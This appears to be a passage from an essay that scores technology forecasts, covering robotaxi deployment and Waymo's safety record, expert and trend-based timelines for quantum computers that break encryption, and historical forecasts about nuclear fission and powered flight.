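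The expected dates kept slipping even as robotaxi use grew, so the delays did not mean that driverless cars were stuck. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In 2021 and 2023, about 60% of survey respondents named regulation as the biggest bottleneck. In 2025 respondents saw cost as the largest problem, which McKinsey took as a sign that the industry was moving from development to deployment.

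In 2025, large-scale robotaxis were forecast to be five years away. If that date keeps slipping by 0.5 years per year, they will arrive in 2035. If it slips by 0.75 years per year, they will arrive in 2045. Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which summarises a World Economic Forum paper, is close to the first estimate. It forecasts large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States.

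### Rodney Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018, near the height of the optimism, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Brooks had by then worked in artificial intelligence for 42 years and co-founded a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners. Brooks dated most of the predictions "no earlier than" a given year and a few "by" a given year. The last column shows where the predictions stood after Brooks revised them in August 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

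| Prediction for the United States | Date given in 2018 | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Brooks counts none, because people help the cars remotely |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | No earlier than 2028 | Graded correct early |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | First date graded correct early; second "in grave danger" |
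| Driverless taxis with free choice of pickup and drop-off | No earlier than 2032 | Disputed |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | No earlier than 2035 | Open |

Brooks graded the 50-city prediction 18 months early. Waymo expected to go from five cities to ten during 2026, and would have had to reach 50 during 2027 to prove the prediction wrong. Brooks also made the prediction easier to prove wrong by agreeing to count taxis that get help from remote staff, though not those with a safety driver in the front.

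Brooks's record is much better than the executives', but most of his predictions give only the earliest date an event might happen, which is easier to get right than the actual date. Still, several could plausibly have been wrong, since companies were promising the same things years sooner. In 2018 many readers thought Brooks was too pessimistic.

Brooks has done worse on the "by" dates, which are a stricter test. Although he is one of the field's best-known sceptics, he was too optimistic about how soon some things would arrive. He expected an American city to close a large area to human drivers, but none is planning to. Outside driving, he expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, which now won't happen.

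### Has the driverless taxi arrived?

Brooks's 2032 prediction was for a driverless taxi that takes people between any two places, at least within a limited area. Waymo has offered what looks very much like this in San Francisco since 2024. A passenger orders a car on a phone, and it arrives empty and drives to the chosen address. If this counts, Brooks's date was eight years too late, while the executives' dates were too early.

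Brooks says Waymo's service doesn't count as driverless, because in 2018 the word meant that no human helped with the driving. Waymo's cars depend on three groups of people. Customer agents deal with passengers' problems. Remote staff advise a car that is stuck, for example by telling it to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers earn around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars ask for advice, but Brooks says people believe that robotaxis do so every few miles.

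A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars can depend on help from staff. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions across the city.

Brooks, a regular passenger, has a second argument that doesn't depend on remote staff. Waymo chooses where to pick up its passengers and rarely dropped Brooks right outside the house, whereas the original prediction was for a service that could do what an ordinary taxi can.

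The other reading starts from what the staff do, which is help cars when needed, without holding a steering wheel or watching the road continuously. Suppose a car averages 15 miles per hour and needs help every five miles, for 30 seconds each time. That is 90 seconds of a person's time per hour, so one person could in theory look after 40 cars. A company would need more staff than that to cope with busy periods, but it would still have removed most of the driver's work. The passenger gets a ride with nobody in the driver's seat, which is what most people wanted from the technology.

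The second reading is stronger if the question is whether driverless taxis have crossed a threshold of usefulness. People pay to ride in them, and regulators allow it. Brooks's own revision also supports this reading. It's hard to justify counting Waymo's cars as driverless taxis when there are too few of them to fill 50 cities, and then excluding them when they contradict the 2032 prediction. Still, Brooks is right that executives in 2017 were promising something more independent, and that the amount of human help will affect whether the business makes money.

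### Where services stand in December 2026

In 2025 eWeek suggested that Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if rides kept growing as they had since 2023, when they were doubling about every five months. The next doubling, to about 500,000, took roughly a year, and Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Growth may have slowed partly because of the work of opening each new city, which BCG's *Here at last the evolution of the robotaxi* estimates can take up to two years and cost $15 million to $30 million.

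Waymo operated in five American metropolitan areas at the end of 2025. It has since expanded to Miami, and in August Brooks expected it to meet its target of ten cities by the end of 2026. Amazon's Zoox is a distant second, serving small areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco. McKinsey counted more than 250,000 commercial robotaxi rides a week in China around the end of 2025. Its *What is a self-driving car?* lists services in cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Wuhan.

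Waymo reports that its cars drove 271 million miles without a driver up to June 2026 and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% below the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers on similar streets. Its cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 it estimates human drivers would have had. Because Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, these figures don't show whether it has passed Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths.

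How safe Waymo looks depends heavily on the human figure it is compared with. Kalra and Paddock's national figure is 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, only slightly above Waymo's 0.67. But that figure includes quiet rural roads and freeways, and leaves out unreported injuries. It also counts injured people, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes that injured anyone. Waymo's own comparison is fairer because it adjusts for location and unreported injuries, but its human average still includes drunk and distracted drivers.

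An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large improvement over human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own data show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

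Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars have had trouble. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. It paused them nationwide in May 2026 after incidents at construction zones, and gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. Separately, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo again paused freeway rides nationwide. It says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

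Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars change so often that miles driven by older versions may be weak evidence about the current ones. Reimer also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. If the public agrees, the required level of safety will rise as the cars spread. A company can also lose permission it already had. A forecast that California would have driverless freeway rides by the end of 2025 was correct, but by December 2026 passengers could no longer take them.

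## Quantum computing: expert surveys, trend models and falling hardware requirements

No quantum computer has broken an encryption key in practical use, so we can't yet fully score forecasts of when one will. But researchers have surveyed the field's experts almost every year since 2019, extrapolated hardware trends and repeatedly recalculated how large a codebreaking machine must be. We can use this work to see whether the forecast dates moved because the machines improved, the estimated hardware requirements fell or the experts changed their minds.

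### The error threshold

A quantum computer needs error correction, which helps only if the hardware is already good enough. The same is true of error correction for ordinary bits. Suppose a computer stores three copies of a bit and takes a majority vote. If each copy flips independently with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. That is 0.03% for p = 1% but 65% for p = 60%, and the extra copies reduce errors only when p is below a threshold of 50%.

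Qubits have a much lower threshold. They suffer from *bit flips* and also from *phase flips*, which change how a qubit's 0 and 1 parts combine. It is also physically impossible to copy an unknown quantum state, so engineers spread one logical qubit over a grid of physical qubits and repeatedly compare neighbours, which reveals errors without revealing the stored data. These comparisons use the same error-prone operations as the rest of the computation, so a bigger grid introduces more errors as well as correcting more.

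For the *surface code*, the best-studied scheme of this kind, the threshold is an error rate of about 1% per operation. If the physical error rate is p, the threshold is p_th and the grid is d qubits wide, the logical qubit's error rate in each round of checks is roughly

0.03 × (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2).

Widening the grid by two qubits multiplies the logical error rate by p / p_th. The formula is accurate only when p is well below p_th, so the first row of the table shows only the direction of the effect.

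| Physical error rate | Logical error, grid 3 wide | 5 wide | 7 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 24% | 48% |
| 0.5% | 0.75% | 0.38% | 0.19% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |

Google gave the first clear demonstration of this effect for stored data with its 105-qubit Willow chip, announced in December 2024. The logical error rate roughly halved each time Google widened the grid, from three to five to seven qubits across. The largest logical qubit kept its data more than twice as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

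Willow had stored a logical qubit but had not computed with many. Its logical qubit still failed about once in a thousand rounds, while breaking a key takes billions of logical operations. If each widening only halves the error rate, a target of one failure in a trillion would take 30 more widenings and about 9,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. If each widening cuts the error rate tenfold, as it would at a physical error rate of 0.1%, the same target would take nine more widenings and about 1,250 physical qubits per logical qubit. Passing the threshold therefore makes a large machine possible in principle, but the machine's size depends largely on how far below the threshold the hardware gets.

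### What the experts said

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that advises the financial industry, has published surveys of quantum computing experts since 2019. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the security company evolutionQ run them. They ask how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years that can factor a 2048-bit number in a day or less.

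Experts surveyed for the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* choose one of seven answers, from "extremely unlikely" (below 1%) to "extremely likely" (above 99%). The middle answer, "about 50%", covers 30% to 70%. The report averages the answers twice, using the bottom of each range for the low estimate and the top for the high estimate, so "about 50%" counts as 30% in the first and 70% in the second.

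The table starts with the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022*. The table's last column gives each survey's low estimate for 2035, interpolated linearly between its answers for ten and fifteen years ahead.

| Survey | Experts | Chance within 10 years | Low estimate for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 10–27% | 23% |
| 2023 | 37 | 17–31% | 23% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | 23% |
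| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% | 28% |

The ten-year figures rose mostly because the deadline moved from 2032 in the first row to 2035 in the last, rather than because experts became much more hopeful. For 2035 itself, the low estimate did not change until the 2025 survey, when it rose five points. The high estimate was 44% in 2022, 40% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. The year in which the midpoint between the two estimates reaches 50% was 2038 in the 2022 survey, 2039 in the 2024 survey and 2038 again in the 2025 survey. Mosca and Piani warn against treating the midpoint as a best estimate, but it is good enough to show that the slip rate was close to zero.

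The first three surveys had 22, 44 and 47 respondents. Their high estimates for the next ten years were all below the 34% of 2024, a record at the time. But these early surveys gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than the 2022 and 2023 surveys did, according to a review by the security consultant Marin Ivezic, also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026). Experts had therefore pushed the date back after 2021, which Mosca and Piani attribute to the pandemic, tighter venture capital and a pause in some research programmes.

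Some experts also had technical reasons. Mosca and Piani (2023), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, quote one who thought the leading type of superconducting qubit would soon reach a limit on scaling. Frank Wilhelm-Mauch, a physicist at Saarland University, said the field was "slightly behind schedule" because logical qubits were still no better than physical ones. A logical qubit on the Willow chip outperformed physical ones a year later. Another respondent had given about the same probabilities every year since 2019 and wrote that this was "intentional". The respondent knew that it pushed the date back by about a year each year, which is a slip rate of 1.

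The 2025 jump may partly reflect changes in the panel's membership, because at least six of the 2024 respondents did not take part in 2025. If the six most pessimistic had dropped out and nobody else had changed their answer, the high estimate would have risen from 34% to 42%. If the two panels had been separate random samples from one population with the spread of opinion seen in 2024, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. Individual changes of mind are a smaller worry, because an expert who moves from "unlikely" to "about 50%" raises the high estimate by only 1.5 points, and a 15-point rise takes about ten such moves. Ivezic therefore overstates the problem a little in saying that two or three people can change the headline in a panel of 26 with such wide answers.

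(Ivezic gives 14% as the low ten-year estimate for 2024, which would make the jump look larger. The correct figure is 19%, as Mosca and Piani (2024), in the executive summary of *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, state. The 14% is that survey's high estimate for five years.)

evolutionQ sells products that protect against quantum computers, as its reports declare, so it benefits if customers expect one soon. Readers can check the averages, since the 2022 and 2024 reports print the number of people who gave each answer. They can't check how the organisers chose whom to ask. The respondents mostly work on quantum computers themselves, and the 2025 panel had nobody based in China.

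The survey also covers, only indirectly, the possibility that the machine never arrives. In the 2024 answers, the average estimated chance of success within 30 years was between 77% and 92%, which leaves 8% to 23% for later or never. One respondent would not go above 50% for any period, because within 20 to 25 years researchers would either reach the goal or understand what prevents it. When Mosca and Piani asked in 2023 what could cause such a long delay, experts thought ordinary engineering difficulties far more likely than new physics.

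Other forecasters gave similar dates. RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020) said codebreaking machines could be available in 12 to 15 years, or between 2032 and 2035. Bashir (2025), writing for a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the expected date for factoring an RSA number on the prediction site Metaculus had moved from 2052 to 2034. That milestone is easier than the survey's because the number need not be 2048 bits long. Even so, the Metaculus date moved by 18 years in a period when the survey's moved by about one.

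### Extrapolating the hardware

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, based their forecast on hardware trends instead of opinion. They collected the specifications of quantum computers built since 2003 and picked out the records set by superconducting machines for number of physical qubits and error rate. They then fitted an exponential trend to each and extrapolated.

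To turn the two trends into one date, they needed a measure that combined them. They estimated how many logical qubits a machine with N physical qubits could support:

logical qubits = N × [4 × log(√10 × p / p_L) / log(p_th / p) + 1]^(−2).

Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is the 1% threshold and p_L is the maximum error rate allowed for a logical qubit, which they set at 10⁻¹⁸. The expression in square brackets is the width of the required grid in qubits, including those that check for errors, so its square is the number of physical qubits per logical qubit. The numerator measures how far the error rate has to fall, and the denominator measures how much each widening of the grid reduces it. As p approaches 1%, the denominator approaches zero and the required grid grows without limit.

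The measure allows fractions, so it can track machines too small to hold one logical qubit of this quality. Sevilla and Riedel treated one logical qubit as proof-of-concept fault tolerance and 4,100 as enough to factor a 2048-bit RSA number.

| Physical error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits for 4,100 logical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 15,200 | 62 million |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 16 million |
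| 0.05% | 2,300 | 9 million |

Their model gave a 90% range of 2026 to 2033 for the first logical qubit, with a median of early 2030. For codebreaking, the range was 2039 to 2058, with a median in the early 2050s. They regarded these dates as optimistic because the model used only the best machines, assumed that error rates would keep falling exponentially, which many experts doubted, and did not account for signs that machines with more qubits tend to have higher error rates.

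Willow has 105 qubits and an error rate of about 0.3%, which gives it a score of 0.007 logical qubits. It would need about 15,200 qubits of the same quality to score 1, and no superconducting machine was close to that size by the end of 2025. The forecast that proof-of-concept fault tolerance had less than a 5% chance of arriving before 2026 was therefore correct by its own definition. It was wrong by a looser definition, because Google had by then shown a logical qubit that lasted longer than the physical qubits it was made from. The two definitions permit different error rates. Willow's logical qubit fails about once in 10³ rounds, while Sevilla and Riedel's definition allows one failure in 10¹⁸.

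This success is little evidence that the later dates are right. The forecast gave only a lower limit for the first milestone, and the model was sensitive to choices that the data couldn't settle. When Sevilla and Riedel used only machines from 2014 onwards, the earliest plausible dates were much earlier. They also tested the model on past years and found that one result in ten fell outside its 90% ranges, as expected, but those tests covered forecasts only a few years ahead.

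A more serious problem with the codebreaking forecast is that the hardware requirements have since fallen. Researchers cut the number of logical qubits needed from about 4,100 to 1,730, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) cut it to 1,433. The forecast also assumed a stricter error rate than necessary. In the 2026 design, each run has about 4 × 10¹³ opportunities for a logical qubit to fail, so a failure rate of around 10⁻¹⁵ would be low enough. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, relaxing the logical error rate to that level alone lowers the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from 4,000 to 2,600.

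The largest reduction in physical qubits comes from replacing the surface code. Pappalardo's design uses a different type of qubit and a different code, and needs about 16 physical qubits for each logical one, including those that move data and prepare special states. It uses 22,593 physical qubits in total, compared with the 16 million that Sevilla and Riedel's formula gives at an error rate of 0.1%.

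Sevilla and Riedel's two median dates imply that the number of logical qubits doubles about every 20 months between 2030 and 2050. At that pace, the smaller number of logical qubits brings the codebreaking date forward by two and a half years. The whole 720-fold reduction would bring it forward by 16 years, to about 2034. The hardware trend comes from a different kind of qubit, so this isn't a sound forecast. But it shows that the assumption they took from other papers, and did not extrapolate, may have mattered as much as the trends they fitted.

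The experts may have done better than the trend model. In the survey that Sevilla and Riedel used for comparison, half the respondents thought a codebreaking quantum computer was likely by 2035, which was very improbable under Sevilla and Riedel's model. It is too early to say who was right, but the estimated hardware requirement has since fallen, which favors the experts' forecast.

### How much hardware is enough?

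The first surface-code estimates, from around 2010, were that factoring a 2048-bit number would take a billion qubits running for ten days. Gidney and Ekerå estimated 20 million qubits in a 2019 preprint. Later estimates are much lower, but they assume different machines and running times, so their qubit counts are not directly comparable.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed errors |
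|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% |
| Gidney, 2025 | About 900,000 | Under a week | 0.1% |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05% phase flips, almost no bit flips |
| The same, with more phase flips | 25,673 | 3.63 days | 0.1% phase flips, almost no bit flips |
| The same, with some bit flips | About 45,000 | At least 3.14 days | 0.05% phase flips, a bit flip about every hour |
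| The same, built for speed | 610,530 | 1.25 hours | 0.05% phase flips, almost no bit flips |

Gidney's 2025 estimate assumes the same hardware as the 2019 one: a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with a round of error checks every microsecond. The number of qubits required fell more than twentyfold, but the running time rose from hours to days. Multiplying the two gives 6.7 million qubit-days in 2019 and at most about 6 million in 2025, so the new method mostly uses a smaller machine for longer.

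Running time also matters for scoring the surveys. Mosca and Piani ask about a machine that can factor a 2048-bit number within 24 hours. Gidney's 2025 design and Pappalardo's smallest ones would take several days. Someone could therefore break a 2048-bit key without meeting the survey's milestone, though for most secrets an attacker can wait a week.

By early 2026 other researchers had lowered the estimated requirement to below 100,000 physical qubits. Their design, called the Pinnacle Architecture, uses *low-density parity-check codes*, which pack many logical qubits into one block instead of giving each its own grid. These codes usually need connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a chip. Ivezic describes the design's assumptions as aggressive.

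Pappalardo's estimate, from October 2026, combines a code of this kind with *cat qubits*, superconducting circuits that each store their state in an electromagnetic field. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips become rare enough to ignore, only phase flips need correcting, which takes far fewer qubits.

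The 22,593-qubit machine would need cat qubits that last about 100 years between bit flips. Pappalardo and colleagues also propose a smaller test problem that requires only two months, but they acknowledge that even two months is far beyond anything measured so far. If cat qubits lasted only an hour between bit flips, they estimate that the machine would need twice as many. That is still 20 times fewer qubits than in Gidney's 2025 design, so the conclusion does not depend entirely on near-perfect hardware. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits and has an interest in showing that machines made with them need fewer parts.

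Between 2010 and 2019 the estimated requirement fell from a billion qubits to 20 million, or about tenfold every five years. Extending that trend in 2019 would have given about 1.5 million qubits for 2025, close to Gidney's actual estimate of 900,000. Many people revised their forecasts after the news in 2025, but a forecaster who tracked requirements as well as machines would already have expected most of the fall. The same trend gives about 800,000 for late 2026, and the cat-qubit estimate is some 35 times lower. A trend through two points is weak evidence, and the cat-qubit design also changes the hardware, but this latest fall looks much more like a surprise than the one in 2025.

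The 2025 survey closed before the estimates below 100,000 appeared, so its 28–49% range does not reflect them. A sharp rise in the next survey's probabilities for 2035 would suggest that the experts had treated the earlier requirement as final.

Quantum computers may break *elliptic-curve* encryption before RSA. Elliptic-curve keys are shorter, and they protect much of the web as well as Bitcoin. Shaw argues in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* that the long focus on 2048-bit RSA now looks misguided because elliptic-curve keys will be vulnerable much sooner. Google estimates that breaking them requires roughly half as many physical qubits as breaking RSA. In March 2026, researchers at the company Oratomic and the California Institute of Technology lowered the estimate to between about 10,000 and 26,000 atoms used as qubits. Atoms are easier to rearrange than circuits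 on a chip, so they suit error-correcting codes that connect distant qubits, but they operate much more slowly.

On Pappalardo's cat qubits, breaking an elliptic-curve key takes 29,588 qubits, slightly more than breaking an RSA key, but it is faster, taking only about an hour. The team reused parts designed for RSA, so a purpose-built machine could probably be smaller. Surveys that cover only RSA would miss the breaking of elliptic-curve keys, even if it happened years earlier and did as much damage.

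### Has the field really changed its mind?

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has spent years correcting exaggerated claims about quantum computers. A decade ago he told people that large, reliable machines were not imminent, and by the end of 2025 he was saying that they plausibly were. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, he denies having reversed himself and quotes a friend's parody of the accusation ("A decade ago you said you were 35. Now you say you're 45"), which compares his changed answer to his change in age.

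The joke describes a slip rate of 0, but Aaronson gave no date in either year and says he still doesn't know how many years it will take, so we can't check whether his expected date stayed the same. He does report that he came to expect the hardware sooner, though his confidence in the theory had not changed. In 2025, several kinds of hardware had reached error rates below 0.1%, the level that Gidney's estimates assume. This led Aaronson to take the plans of Google, Quantinuum, QuEra and PsiQuantum for 2028 or 2029 more seriously.

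Aaronson does not extend this trust to the whole industry. He divides it into companies trying to solve the technical problems and companies that have concentrated on selling shares, and sees almost no overlap. We would therefore learn little about the first group from a collection of company deadlines that mixed the two.

The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for many years that noise will prevent large quantum computers from ever working. If he is right, the requirement estimates are irrelevant, because error correction will fail before a machine reaches the estimated size. Aaronson says that each experimental success makes his own worry quieter, "until now it can barely be heard". When a commenter on his blog proposed another physical limit, he replied that circuits with several thousand operations had shown no sign of one.

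Gidney, whose estimates did much to shorten people's timelines, answered that this reasoning needs caution. Google had also tested a simpler code that corrects only one type of error. The code's error rate stopped improving at about one in a million, apparently because of rare bursts of errors from sources such as cosmic rays. Changes to the chip lowered this floor to about one in ten billion. But Willow's full logical qubit fails about once in a thousand rounds, which would have hidden even the original floor. Today's machines could likewise have some other rare problem that no one can detect.

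Such a problem could ruin a long calculation. At a million rounds a second, an error floor of one in a million per round means that a logical qubit fails about every second. At one in ten billion, it fails about every three hours, but in a machine with 1,433 logical qubits, one would still fail about every seven seconds. A single run of Pappalardo's factoring design takes nearly eight hours.

Gidney proposes waiting for a result so clear that it needs no statistics. He plans to "declare victory" over Kalai and other sceptics when logical operations fail only about once in a trillion times, and he puts the chance that at least one group reaches that error rate before 2030 at more than 90%. This is a better test than most forecasts in the field because it specifies an error rate, a date and a probability, and the answer will come years before most experts expect a codebreaking machine.

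Outsiders may have less information by then. Aaronson warned that researchers will at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what it takes to break real encryption, as physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission by 1940. He added that this may already have happened. Pappalardo's team published such an estimate ten months later, so not everyone has stopped. But if the best results become secret, the published requirement will be only an upper limit on the real one. In the 2025 survey, most of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret work thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

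## Technologies that did cross a threshold, and collections of scored forecasts

Fusion power and codebreaking quantum computers have not arrived, so the only forecasts of them we can score so far are ones that were too early. Someone who predicted fusion power by 2020 was wrong, but we can't yet say by how much, and we can't score people who said 2045 or never. To score both optimists and pessimists, we need technologies whose arrival dates we know. Nuclear fission and powered flight are two of the most famous, and in both cases well-informed people were far too pessimistic.

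### Nuclear fission

In 1932 John Cockcroft, later the director at Harwell, and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, roughly 35 times the energy of a fast proton. But fewer than one proton in a million split a nucleus, so the experimenters got back at most about 0.003% of the energy they put into the beam.

Ernest Rutherford, who ran their laboratory in Cambridge, called hopes of power from such experiments "moonshine" in a speech in September 1933. Newspaper reports of the speech differ in their exact wording but agree on that word. He was right about the method he knew, since nobody has produced useful power by firing protons at lithium.

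Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a different method. Nuclei repel protons but not neutrons, particles that physicists had discovered only the year before. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing of any such element, then spent years looking for one. On 21 December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, to suggest withdrawing it.

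That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported finding barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei had split in two, releasing about 200 million electronvolts each. Szilard hurriedly cancelled his request. He had reasonably become less hopeful after each failure, so his estimate was at its lowest just before the discovery.

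Physicists still didn't know whether a chain reaction was possible. According to Szilard's later account, Enrico Fermi called it a remote possibility in early 1939 and, when a colleague asked what that meant, said 10%. By April, teams in Paris and New York had found that each split released between two and four neutrons, which made a chain reaction much more plausible.

A bomb seemed out of reach because a small lump of uranium loses too many neutrons through its surface. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a chain reaction would need about 40 tonnes of uranium oxide. Niels Bohr had realised that slow neutrons mainly split uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and he doubted that anyone could separate enough of it for a bomb. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Birmingham, calculated how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need.

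| Source of the figure | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Perrin, 1939 | Uranium oxide | About 40 tonnes |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Pure uranium-235 | About 0.6 kg |
| Britain's MAUD committee, 1941 | Uranium-235 | About 11 kg |
| Bomb dropped on Hiroshima, 1945 | Enriched uranium | 64 kg |

Frisch and Peierls's figure was about 80 times too low for a bare sphere of uranium-235. They had assumed that fast neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than they do, which made the sphere's radius about four times too small and its volume more than sixty times too small. Their estimate persuaded the British government to take a bomb seriously, and that conclusion still held after the correction because an aircraft can carry even 64 kg. The estimate fell sharply and then rose a hundredfold, whereas estimates for codebreaking quantum computers have kept falling.

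The MAUD committee, which the British government set up to study the possibility of a uranium bomb, forecast in July 1941 that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The first uranium bomb was ready in the summer of 1945, so the work took four years instead of two and a half, even with far more American money than the committee had assumed. Outsiders could not have made this forecast because physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. Aaronson cited this halt in publication as a precedent for quantum computing.

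A reactor doesn't need separated uranium, but it has a sharp threshold of its own. Let k be the average number of new splits that each split causes. One split then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

splits, as long as k is below 1.

| k | Total splits started by one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Fermi's team estimated from a test in 1941 that even a very large stack of their uranium and graphite would reach a neutron multiplication factor of only 0.87, below the 1 needed to sustain a chain reaction. With purer materials, the estimate passed 1 in the summer of 1942. On 2 December, a stack in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, producing half a watt. Fermi had by then predicted the required height to within about one layer out of 57.

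Less than four years had passed since Szilard gave up. A forecaster tracking the energy returned by proton beams would have had no sign in 1938 that a reactor was near. One who knew k in 1941 would have known what to measure and roughly how far it had to rise. Rutherford gave no date, and how wrong he was depends on the milestone. The Chicago reactor came nine years after his speech, but the first nuclear plant to supply a grid, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, didn't open until 1954.

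### Powered flight

In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Later retellings often change the figure to a thousand years. Either way, it is a recollection from after the forecast had been proved wrong.

A measurement had discouraged him. Engineers calculated a wing's lift as

lift = k × S × V² × C,

where S is its area, V its speed, C a number that depends on its shape and angle, and k (unrelated to the k of a reactor) a constant for air pressure. The brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they tested some 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel and worked out better values for C. They also concluded that k was about 0.0033, in pounds, square feet and miles per hour, instead of the 0.005 that engineers had used for more than a century. Their next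 glider flew much as they had calculated.

With these numbers they could work out what an aeroplane needed. Their 1903 machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had 510 square feet of wing. If C was 0.5, it had to fly at about 30 miles per hour to stay up. Overcoming 90 pounds of drag at that speed took 7.2 horsepower. Their engine produced about 12 horsepower, which left 9 after the propellers lost a quarter of it. On 17 December 1903 the machine flew 852 feet.

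The public had been following Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had $50,000 from the War Department. His aeroplane fell into the Potomac River on 7 October and again on 8 December. Two days after the first crash, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take "from one million to ten million years". This was a joke that compared engineers with the evolution of birds, though people often quote it as a forecast.

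The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a more serious argument that same month. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its wing area fourfold but its weight eightfold, so a machine big enough for a person should be much harder to fly than a model. The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so a heavier machine can fly if its engine is powerful enough for its weight. Langley's engine already was, at about 2.4 pounds per horsepower without its cooling system, compared with about 15 for the Wrights' engine. The crashes were therefore poor evidence that engines were too heavy. Langley had trouble with launching and with the frame's strength, and had done much less than the Wrights to learn how to control an aeroplane in flight.

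### The bias in famous cases

People remember these stories because the experts were wrong. Suppose experts dismiss 100 proposed technologies, each with a 3% chance of appearing within ten years. Their judgement would be excellent, but about three of the technologies would still appear, and people would write about those dismissals and not the other 97. The stories can show how a forecast failed and what evidence would have improved it, but not how often sceptics are wrong.

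*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared a broader set of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change, and technical experts did little better than anyone else, if at all. So Rutherford's mistake isn't a reason to generally discount experts who expect no change, or to trust those who promise it.

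### How often forecasts come true

Later researchers took forecasts from published documents and tried to score all of them. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?". About 45 had an average rating good enough to count as accurate.

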